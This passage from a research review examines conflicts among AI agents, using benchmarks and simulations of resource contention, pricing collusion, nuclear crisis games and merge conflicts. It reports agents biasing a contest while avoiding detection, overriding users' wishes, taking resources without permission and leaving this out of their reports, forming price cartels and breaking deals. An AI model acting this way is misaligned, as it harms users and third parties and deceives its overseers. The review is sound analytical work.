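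Several Mythos 5 episodes ended in a contest in which the agents agreed to test how well the program ran in each language and keep the best performer. In one episode, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

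The contest was far better than endless sabotage, and no outcome could have satisfied all three users. But the agents had settled the users' dispute without consulting them, under rules that one side had tried to bias in its own favor. A user who saw only the peaceful ending would have no reason to suspect this.

The result may not apply to agents from different developers. Every episode involved three copies of one model, which probably recognise each other's reasoning and reach the same compromise more easily. Anthropic also trained Mythos 5 differently from the older models, so the improvement may come from a more cooperative disposition rather than greater capability.

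### Taking what another task is using

Agents can also do harm when no one opposes them. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 268 ordinary tasks that needed something already in use, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. The agent could stop the existing task but did not have permission to. Ideally, it would look for a way to do both tasks and, if it found none, explain the problem and let the user decide.

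Across 17 models, agents finished their own task and made the existing one fail in 44.5% of runs. They explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and interfered deliberately in 68.5% of those. In about a third of the successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Instructing agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the takeover rate by only about six percentage points.

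The results for individual models help separate willingness from ability. The table shows results for some of the models that Xie and colleagues ran in Claude Code, a program that connects a model to its tools.

| Model | Interfered deliberately | Finished its task while the other failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 70.2% | 61.2% |
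| GLM-4.7 | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.6% | 25.2% |

Deliberate interference rose by 9 points and successful takeovers by 20 from the smallest Qwen model to Qwen3.8-Max, and by 4 and 14 points from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.3. The newer models were slightly more inclined to interfere and considerably better at achieving their goals by interfering. This is some of the clearest support for the strong form of the claim, because the same inclination does more harm in a more competent agent.

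This is not a general rule, however. Claude Sonnet 5 interfered least of all the models tested, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models had interference rates between 43% and 59%, compared with 68% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Xie and colleagues designed these cases to provoke a clash and describe the benchmark as a stress test, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents interfere in ordinary use.

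Agents seem to interfere much more when something blocks their task than when sabotage is merely available. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents that must earn energy to survive, an agent could spend a small amount to make a job worthless to anyone who tried it. Only one agent did so, four times in all. Spoiling a job did not help the saboteur complete its own work, which may be why the others ignored the option.

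Agents also recognise conflicts more easily than they resolve them. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports contradicted the evidence or one another. The conflict was therefore in the agents' information rather than their goals. Stronger models checked the evidence where weaker ones accepted the reports, but even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 28.7% of the tasks. Models often omitted the last steps, such as releasing a shared file so that another agent could use it.

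### Agreeing on a price

Agents with conflicting goals may also cooperate too well. In a Bertrand pricing game, rival shops sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three shops each pay 10 for an item and there are 30 customers. If all three charge 12, each sells 10 items and earns 20. If one shop cuts its price to 11.99, it gets all 30 customers and earns almost 60, so in a one-round game competition should push the price close to 10.

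In a repeated game, shops can hold the price at 12 by playing grim trigger, which means cutting the price to 10 permanently if anyone cheats. If the probability of another round is p, a shop can expect to earn 20/(1 − p) in total by charging 12, or about 60 once and nothing afterwards by cheating, so colluding pays if p is at least 2/3. More competitors should make collusion harder to sustain. With eight shops, each would earn only 7.5 a round by colluding, and p would have to be at least 7/8.

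Anthropic placed three to eight agents in such a game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Anthropic calls both results collusion. The agents' messages make this clear in the first case. The second is less certain, because fierce competition also leads shops to charge identical prices, but lower ones, and Anthropic doesn't report price levels for those runs. If prices did stay well above 10, banning private messages between agents would do little for customers. Economists have long had the same worry about simpler pricing algorithms in real markets.

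Copies of one model may find it unusually easy to settle on a common price, but they can also abandon an agreement together. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their earnings.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has run the same kind of competition between models from different developers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus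 5 also recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later moved towards fixing them.

Opus 5 made the most money of the three, so deceit did not obviously hurt it. The count of broken truces may be misleading, because an agent that makes more deals has more to break. Breaking a price agreement also harms the other sellers but helps customers, so not every betrayal in this simulation is bad for people.

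Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and the earlier Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. This fits Hammond and colleagues' forecast that collusion will grow as agents improve. With so few runs, though, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents far more than Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude.

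### Simulated international crises

The stakes are highest where agents might advise governments. SIPRI has described a hypothetical scenario in which two states' cyber-agents, one attacking and one defending, each learn that aggression works and draw both states into escalating conflict. Simulations can help show whether models behave this way.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

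Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minor gesture to complete surrender. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever chose a concession, even when it was losing.

Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time while the stakes were low, but went beyond its announcements once the conflict turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the final turn against an opponent that had just cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint.

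To imitate accidents in a real crisis, the software occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one and told only that side. GPT-5.2 started two all-out nuclear wars, both because the software had replaced an already very aggressive action. Gemini started one deliberately. Accidents are most dangerous when agents have already escalated close to all-out war, so a habit of escalating can cause a disaster that no agent chose.

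Payne's design may have encouraged escalation. Every game produced a winner, so a model that made concessions risked losing without gaining anything in return, and the models had no real population to protect. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the other details in those scenarios. The most important limitation for the capability claim is that Payne did not test weaker models in the same games. The experiment shows that capable models can escalate with considerable cunning, but it does not show that they escalate more than less capable models would.

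*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions instead of whole games. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Payne's much higher rate may partly reflect the length of the games, which averaged nearly 16 turns. If a side had a 10% chance of making a nuclear choice on each turn, independently of the others, it would make at least one in about 80% of 15-turn games.

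Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Payne attributes a distinct personality to each model from 14 appearances per model, and this instability suggests that some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

### Frequency, severity, speed and complexity

The researchers created the conflicts in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether conflicts arise more often as agents improve. They do show how often an agent behaves badly in a conflict, but the evidence is mixed. Cooperation fell in one developer's small models and rose in another's. Deliberate interference rose slightly across the Qwen and GLM models and fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. Greater capability alone therefore does not predict whether a model will behave better or worse in a conflict.

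The case that conflicts become more severe is stronger. The more capable Qwen and GLM models turned more of their interference attempts into takeovers, and o3-mini's agents destroyed more of their own earnings as they reasoned harder. However, Mythos 5 sometimes repaired the damage it had done, which the older Claude models rarely did. The experiments measure harm in tokens, failed tasks and lost access, so there is no common scale for combining their findings.

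Conflicts between more capable agents seem to end sooner. In Anthropic's programming experiment, most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were over within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unsettled after four. Faster settlement is good in itself, but it gives people less time to step in. A supervisor who checked the system every few hours could miss an entire conflict, including a lockout and its reversal.

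Complexity is the hardest of the four to judge because nobody has measured it. Opus 4.6 was already disguising its programs, so deception predates the strongest models. Newer models add tactics that depend on agreement, such as proposing a contest and shaping its rules, or joining a cartel and then undercutting it. This fits the middle form of the capability claim, that agents' failures change in kind. The change also makes failures harder to detect, because every agent can accept the result of a contest whether or not it was fair.

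## Simulations of agents competing for a limited resource

Agents can get in each other's way without meaning to. If several of them request the same charging point or server at the same moment, they can overload it.

The standard model of agents competing for a limited resource is the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur based on a bar in Santa Fe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes N people who decide each week whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. They can't consult one another, so each must predict attendance from past weeks. In the versions below, N agents decide whether to use a resource that can serve C of them, and an overload is a round in which more than C agents try to use it.

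If every agent uses the same forecast, the forecast will be wrong. For example, if all the agents predict an empty bar, they all go and fill it. Agents here gain by choosing differently from one another, which is the reverse of the purchasing agents' coordination game.

### What correlated behaviour does to demand

Suppose three agents share a resource that can serve only one at a time, and each asks for it a third of the time. The table shows how often none, one, two, or all three ask at once when the agents decide independently, when they always make the same choice, and when they take turns.

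| Agents asking | Independent | Always alike | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| **Overload (2 or 3)** | **25.9%** | **33.3%** | **0%** |

Average demand is exactly 1 in every column. Independent agents overload the resource in 7/27 of rounds, usually by one request. Agents that always make the same choice overload it in 1/3 of rounds, because all three request it at once, and leave it idle in the other 2/3.

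Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the general formula. If each agent asks with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In the table, ρ is 0 for independent agents, 1 for agents that choose alike and −1/2 for agents that take turns. The variances are therefore 2/3, 2 and 0, respectively.

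Higher variance in demand makes overloads larger but not always more frequent. Suppose seven agents share a resource that can serve one agent per round, and each requests it in a seventh of rounds. If they choose independently, they overload it in 26% of rounds. If they all make the same choice, they overload it in only 14%, but each overload involves all seven agents. Overloads of that size might be disastrous for a power grid, even if they are tolerable for a queue.

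People handle games of competing for a limited resource fairly well as a group. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which the number of people entering a market settled near its capacity, although individual choices remained hard to predict.

### Do larger models cause more overloads?

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments, each lasting 30 to 100 rounds, in which three or four agents shared a resource that could serve one or two of them per round. The agents knew the number of agents (N), the resource's capacity (C) and recent demand, but could not communicate. An agent won a round if it requested the resource and there was room, or if it held back and the resource was overloaded. Each agent's goal was to win as often as possible.

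When four agents competed for a resource with room for two, groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents flipping coins would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. All six are now old. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents increase the rate of failure.

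The comparison can't support that conclusion on its own. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personality instructions and in how much randomness the software added, and they give no margins of error. The personality instructions had a large effect. In groups of three larger models sharing a resource that served one, overloads ranged from 25% of rounds when all the agents were cautious to 89% when all were optimists. This 64-point range is more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models, so a modest imbalance in personalities could have produced that gap.

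Coin flipping is also a strange standard for agents trying to win. If three of the four agents flip coins, the fourth should ask. Asking wins if at most one other agent asks, which happens half the time, while holding back wins only if all three others ask, which happens one time in eight. If all four agents reason this way, asking remains the better choice until each asks about 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in about 57% of rounds. Each agent then wins 28% of rounds, compared with 31% when all four flip coins, so the game is a mild social dilemma. The smaller models came close to this selfish equilibrium, and the larger ones overshot it.

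The larger models must have asked for the resource too often. An overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that average demand was at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, when capacity was 2. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the larger models' choices more correlated, but correlation spreads demand around its average without raising the average. Independent agents that each asked 74% of the time would have produced the same overload rate.

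Another of Mori and Johnson's results is hard to reconcile with the headline overload rate of 72.5%. They sorted agents by behaviour, and placed 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with larger models in a category whose members contributed to an overload in 21% of rounds on average. At the headline rate, the average agent in those experiments would have contributed in at least 54% of rounds. The headline figure may come from only some of the runs.

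### Seven small agents and a reversal

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents sharing a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents used very small language models, such as a cheap offline device might run, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

In the versions that use the models' forecasts, each model reads recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next one. Software that knows C turns this prediction into f, the forecast chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, and asks for the resource with probability

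df + (1 − d)(1 − f).

An agent with d = 1 follows its forecast and asks for the resource when it expects room, while an agent with d = 0 asks when it expects a crowd. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Dispositions change | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
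| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, Level 1 had the fewest overloads and Level 2 the most. Above a capacity-to-population ratio (C/N) of about 0.6, Levels 4 and 5 had almost none. The overload curves crossed near 0.5. Johnson concludes that this ratio, which an operator can know in advance, determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

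The comparison gives Level 1 a large advantage. Its software has each agent request the resource with probability C/N, capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand equals capacity without any forecasting. Agents at the other levels have to infer demand. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to use identical cheap software, but this would match Level 1 only if the software were given both numbers. Level 2 also uses identical agents, and it did worst under scarcity.

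The design also helps explain why the most sophisticated agents do well only when capacity exceeds half the number of agents. Levels 4 and 5 start with dispositions spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose every agent forecasts a 10% chance of room. The pure follower asks with probability 10%, its opposite with probability 90%, and the agent in the middle with probability 50%. Expected demand across all seven agents is 3.5. If the forecast rises to 80%, expected demand is still 3.5, because each follower's change is offset by an agent with the opposite disposition. This demand is too high for a resource that serves one, two or three agents, but usually fits one that serves five or six. In practice the forecasts differ and the dispositions shift, but Johnson reports that average demand at Level 5 stayed around 3 to 4 even when capacity was plentiful.

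Few overloads can therefore mean that agents are wasting the resource. With a capacity of six, agents at Level 1 overload the resource in 34% of rounds, but their average demand is six places, which matches capacity. Demand of 3 to 4 leaves at least two places empty.

Johnson also reports that some agents profit while the system fails. When capacity was one, Level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the followers won 84% of the time. But holding back during an overload counts as a win, so at least 76 of those 84 percentage points must come from rounds in which the winning agent used nothing.

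"Sophistication" in the five levels means mixing models, adjusting each agent's disposition by small random amounts, and adding groups. None of the levels tests capability itself. Johnson programmed the rules for joining and leaving groups, so the agents did not invent the groups. The simulation shows that a feature can help at one capacity and hurt at another, but not what happens when the agents become more intelligent.

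### Why copies crowd together

Other experiments isolate correlated behaviour more directly. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The models often wrote that they should choose something obscure, so they understood this second task better than they performed it.

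Better reasoning alone can't ensure that identical agents choose different options. Suppose two copies must choose different options from A and B, and each independently picks A with probability p. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If they don't randomise, they always choose the same option. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) states more generally that identical agents can't obtain the best payoff in such games without randomness. Predicting the other agent doesn't help either, because an agent that predicts its own copy just repeats its own reasoning (*Theory of Scene*, 2026).

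*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested current models on a more practical version. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one chance left to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and every agent saw a record showing that it was working again.

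Agents running on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost all chose A, finishing about six jobs and leaving B idle. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake. They favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs. Independent agents that each chose A with probability 0.74 would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

Selfishness does not explain the crowding. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of success at A and is certain to succeed at B. The agents initially didn't know how many others remained, but Haiku's agents still all chose A when the researchers told them the number.

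Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1, with no instruction on how to use it. When the nine numbers differed, Sol's groups finished 7.25 jobs instead of 6.00, and Gemini's 7.25 instead of 5.04. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol's groups finished 5.12, because whole groups sometimes switched to B together. Haiku and Luna barely responded to the numbers.

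Two copies of a model can also tell themselves apart by their roles. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication and scored them on a scale where 0 is a game's worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is its best joint result. In the two-player game that rewards different choices, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several small open models scored below −0.5. Copies with identical inputs can't score as well as Luna did, so its copies probably used their positions as Player 1 and Player 2. Because of the expense, the study did not test Luna or Gemini 3.5 Flash, the other leading model, in the harder games with four or more agents.

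These results support the weak form of the capability claim, since strong current models still crowd a resource when they receive the same information. They don't support the strong form, because Sol and Opus crowded no more than the smaller Haiku did, and Sol made better use of the private numbers. But the lightweight Gemini model also used those numbers well, so this skill doesn't always increase with capability.

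### Queues and jobs

Simulations that limit agents to a fixed choice between two servers don't let them repeat a request, as real software can. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

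Most of those requests must have been repeats, so they don't represent 2.4 million lost jobs. Anthropic also doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted from orderly agents. But the run shows how a shortage can make itself worse. When a request takes almost no effort, each agent gains by asking more often, and the extra requests use up the bandwidth they all need.

Anthropic attributes such failures to conformity. Its agents chose the same branch name for their software, and in several runs of a writing workshop they gave their first stories the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. The flooding may have had a simpler cause, since even agents that think differently have a reason to repeat a request when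 there is no penalty for doing so.

*The Energy Society* reports more mixed results. Five small models, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, spend energy on every word they generate and earn it by answering exam questions, called jobs. If several agents pick the same job, those that answer correctly split the reward. Each of the 30 rounds offers 12 jobs. An agent that runs out of energy stops unless another agent donates some.

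The two largest models ran out of energy first because they used more energy per word and wrote more, not because they failed to coordinate. When the researchers set the same rate of energy use per word for every model, all five survived.

Agents chose the same job more often without discussion, but this may be partly because they survived longer. These collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run among agents told to maximise their own energy (the competitive version), and from 8.6 to 21.4 among agents told to maximise the group's. Talking uses energy, so without discussion more agents stayed active and could collide. In the competitive version, the same number of active agents picking jobs at random would have collided roughly 11 times with discussion and 17 times without it. Longer survival could therefore account for most of the increase in that version, where even agents that held discussions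 avoided one another no better than chance.

Halving the number of jobs increased collisions but did not cause a collapse either. The three smaller models stayed active throughout the competitive runs, possibly because agents spent less energy choosing from a shorter list. The simulation had only five runs per condition and no large models, so it mainly shows that scarcity does not always lead to collapse.

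### When randomness, diversity or an allocator helps

Choosing at random helps when agents can't communicate but know roughly how much capacity there is and how many others want it. It works poorly when three agents compete for one place, because independent choices still cause an overload in a quarter of rounds. It works much better with many agents. If 300 agents share a resource that serves 100 and each asks a quarter of the time, average demand is 75 with a standard deviation of 7.5. Overloads are then very rare, because demand would have to be more than three standard deviations above average.

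That safety depends on the agents acting independently. With a correlation of just 0.05 between them, the formula above gives a standard deviation of about 30, which puts capacity less than one standard deviation above average demand. An operator therefore has to measure both how often each agent requests the resource and how similarly the agents behave in the same situation.

The randomness also has to affect the final decision. Mori and Johnson found that flipping 15% of agents' choices kept their decisions more random than relying only on temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies. Ballestero and colleagues found that a higher temperature helped copies give different answers but made them worse at matching each other's answers. Random choices are unsuitable when agents need to agree, for example on which side of the road to clear for an ambulance.

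Diversity helps if it makes agents respond differently to the same news. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of the same model, but when the aim was to differ, they still agreed more often than people did. Buying agents from several developers may therefore reduce crowding without removing it. In Johnson's simulation, diverse agents can still ask for too much, because variety doesn't match demand to capacity.

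Giving every agent the same live information can lead them to crowd onto the same resource. In a test by Ezaki and colleagues with two working servers, A and B, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose A, the ten it rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the counts. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) similarly found that ten copies of a small model tended to do worse in an El Farol game as they saw more of each other's past choices. But in Ezaki and colleagues' recovery experiments, agents also used the counts to learn that a failed server was working again, so hiding them prevents some crowding but may keep agents from discovering available capacity.

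An allocator, such as a queue, a booking system or a rota, can fill every place without an overload, which independent choice can't do, but it has to decide for every agent. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with low private numbers to use server B and let the rest choose, Haiku's groups finished more jobs but Luna's finished fewer, because too many of Luna's free agents also chose B. A rule that assigned every agent to a server raised Sol and Haiku to 7.46 jobs. Directly assigning seven agents to A and two to B would have finished all eight.

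Prices can partly coordinate agents without assigning anyone a place. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the agents do. The agents make almost the same choices at first, but whether they keep doing so depends on those market rules rather than on the models. A small charge per request would have given the agents in Anthropic's job queue a reason to stop asking 30 times a second.

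When Ezaki and colleagues cut the number of waiting jobs from nine to six, or gave agents a second chance to submit, the agents no longer lost any work by crowding onto one server. Operators can let agents all make the same choice if they have spare capacity or the jobs can wait.

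## Failures recorded in running systems

Records of running systems can show whether agents interfere with each other in ordinary use and whether this harms anyone. The experiments above can't show either, because researchers set up every situation in them. Records may also reveal problems that nobody thought to test.

A list of incidents usually leaves out the interactions that went well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. Companies also choose what to publish, and many failures go unnoticed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that 75% of failures produced plausible but unusable output without raising any error, so a log that recorded only crashes would miss them.

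In ordinary use, people give a better model harder work, so it can have a higher recorded failure rate than the old model even if it would do better on any particular task.

### The Berkeley classification

The standard classification of recorded failures comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, which are logs of what agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They sorted the failures into 14 types, which fall into three groups:

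- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores its task or its assigned role, repeats a step, loses part of the conversation, or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent restarts the conversation, drifts away from the task, or ignores what another agent has told it.
- **Verification:** the team doesn't check its result, or checks it badly.

These records come from working software, but the agents were running benchmarks rather than doing a job for customers. The models tested, such as the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7, are now old.

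Three annotators applied the classification to only 15 traces and reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A type of failure that occurs in 2% of traces has a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 15, so the score mostly reflects the common types. A language model labelled most of the remaining traces. Its agreement score with human labels was 0.77, which is fairly high, but *MAESTRO* found that different models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they judge the same output.

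Many of the 14 types are not coordination failures, because an agent working alone can also repeat a step or forget what it was told. Reid and colleagues count only failures that arise between agents, such as a botched handover or a false belief that spreads from one agent to the next, and treat single-agent errors as background. *MAADBench* (2026) draws a similar distinction by adding two groups to the Berkeley classification, one for an individual agent's mistakes, such as bad arithmetic, and one for errors that spread to later steps.

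The Berkeley classification also fits some systems better than others. It comes from teams whose agents share a workspace and a goal, so it mainly describes miscoordination. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people and hold private information. Some of their failures are missing from the classification, and others are failures for one person but loyal service to another. The classification also includes the loss of a shared conversation history, which can't happen to agents that each keep their own records.

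*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) tested how well the Berkeley classification fits problems that developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It sorted the problems into 65 types, and 63% of the reported failures belonged to types with no Berkeley counterpart. When the researchers checked 50 failures individually, they judged that 39 lay outside the Berkeley classification, compared with 33 of the same 50 when sorted by type. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, a chance-corrected agreement score of about 0.3. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but by either method, most of what goes wrong when people build and maintain these systems falls outside the Berkeley types.

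Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures they found. Testing this would require running the same tasks on older and newer models. *MAADBench* applies the classification to five models, and *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies it to teams running on newer open models, including GPT-oss-20B. But both use their own tasks and systems, so their results can't show whether any type of failure has become rarer since the Berkeley runs.

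Lai and colleagues gave computer tasks to 15 models, which failed on 58% to 72% of closing actions, such as handing over a job. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both failed on more than 58%, so current models still have this problem. The narrow range suggests that the failure rate does not fall quickly as models improve.

### Clashes in shared code

GitHub also records agents' everyday work, including cases where nothing went wrong. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five coding products, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In 40% of the 2,807 projects, at least two agent-written requests were open at the same time.

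To see how often such requests clash, the researchers tried to merge one pair from each of 747 projects and could test 716 of the pairs. The requests conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. Most of the conflicts were competing edits to the same part of a file. In about 42% of conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other was changing, or both had created different versions of the same new file.

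This is among the clearest records of agents from different developers interfering with one another, but it doesn't show that mixing products causes the extra conflicts. Mixed-product pairs made up only 0.5% of all simultaneous pairs and came from just 122 projects. Those projects may be busier, or may have several people each directing an agent without telling the others. Comparing the mixed-product pairs with same-product pairs from the same 122 projects would help rule out these explanations.

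A conflict can also be harmless, because the merging software stops and reports it, and the project's owner may have wanted only one of the two changes. However, two changes can merge cleanly and still break the program, as happened in the *CooperBench* experiments, and this test would not detect that.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found in *AgenticFlict* that 27.7% of the 107,026 agent pull requests they could test conflicted with the main version of the project. The main version may contain people's work as well as agents', so these conflicts may not all be between agents.

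The conflict rate depends heavily on which requests are counted. Ogenrwot and Businge started with 932,791 requests but kept only the 142,652 that had not been merged, and a request that conflicts is less likely to be merged. If none of the merged requests had ever conflicted, the rate for the whole collection would be only about 4%. The true rate is probably between 4% and 28%, since some developers will have fixed a conflict before merging.

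The conflict rate also varied by product, from 15.4% for GitHub Copilot to 32.3% for Codex. Larger changes conflicted more often, with a rate of 9.9% for requests that changed about two lines and nearly 30% for those that changed about 25. So a product that people use for bigger jobs will have more conflicts, even if its agents are just as careful.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

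The strongest field evidence of harm to outsiders concerns software much older than today's agents. German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public register since 2013. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

Stations did not announce that they had bought the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones had. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe the method in an article with the same title. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to the oil price and to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four behaviors fell within the same four weeks.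 About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software's sellers were promoting it.

Well-managed stations may buy new software sooner and may also earn more for other reasons. To isolate the software's effect, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it. If a brand's head office pays for the software, a station may adopt it whether or not the station is well managed. By this method, adoption raised margins (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) by about 15% on average.

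An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used three signs of adoption instead of four, and the two versions give different averages.

| | 2021 draft | Final study |
|---|---|---|
| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every station in a small local market adopted | about 38% | almost 40% |

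The last row changed little, although it covers markets with two stations in the draft and those with two or three in the final study. In both versions, margins in these markets rose only if every station adopted. The estimated rise in average prices in two-station markets was 4 cents a litre in the draft, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

Better forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help stations that have no local rival or whose rival sets prices by hand. In the draft, neither kind of station gained detectably. A brand-wide decision to charge more is also hard to reconcile with these results, since it should have raised margins where only one station had adopted the software. The software seems to have weakened competition. Where both stations had adopted it, each became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to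 follow a price rise. This may have discouraged price cuts, because a station gains few customers by undercutting a rival that matches it at once.

This resembles grim trigger, but with a milder punishment. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence that any station or software company broke competition law. They also couldn't see which software each station used. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, their prices may have moved together because of its design rather than because two separate programs learned to avoid competing.

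Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show in a model that even very simple pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion. Suppose one retailer updates its prices every hour and always charges 1% less than a slower rival. The rival knows that cutting its price won't make it the cheaper shop, so it keeps its price high, and the faster retailer charges almost as much. In a 2019 draft, Brown and MacKay use linear rules, which set a retailer's price at a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of its rival's.

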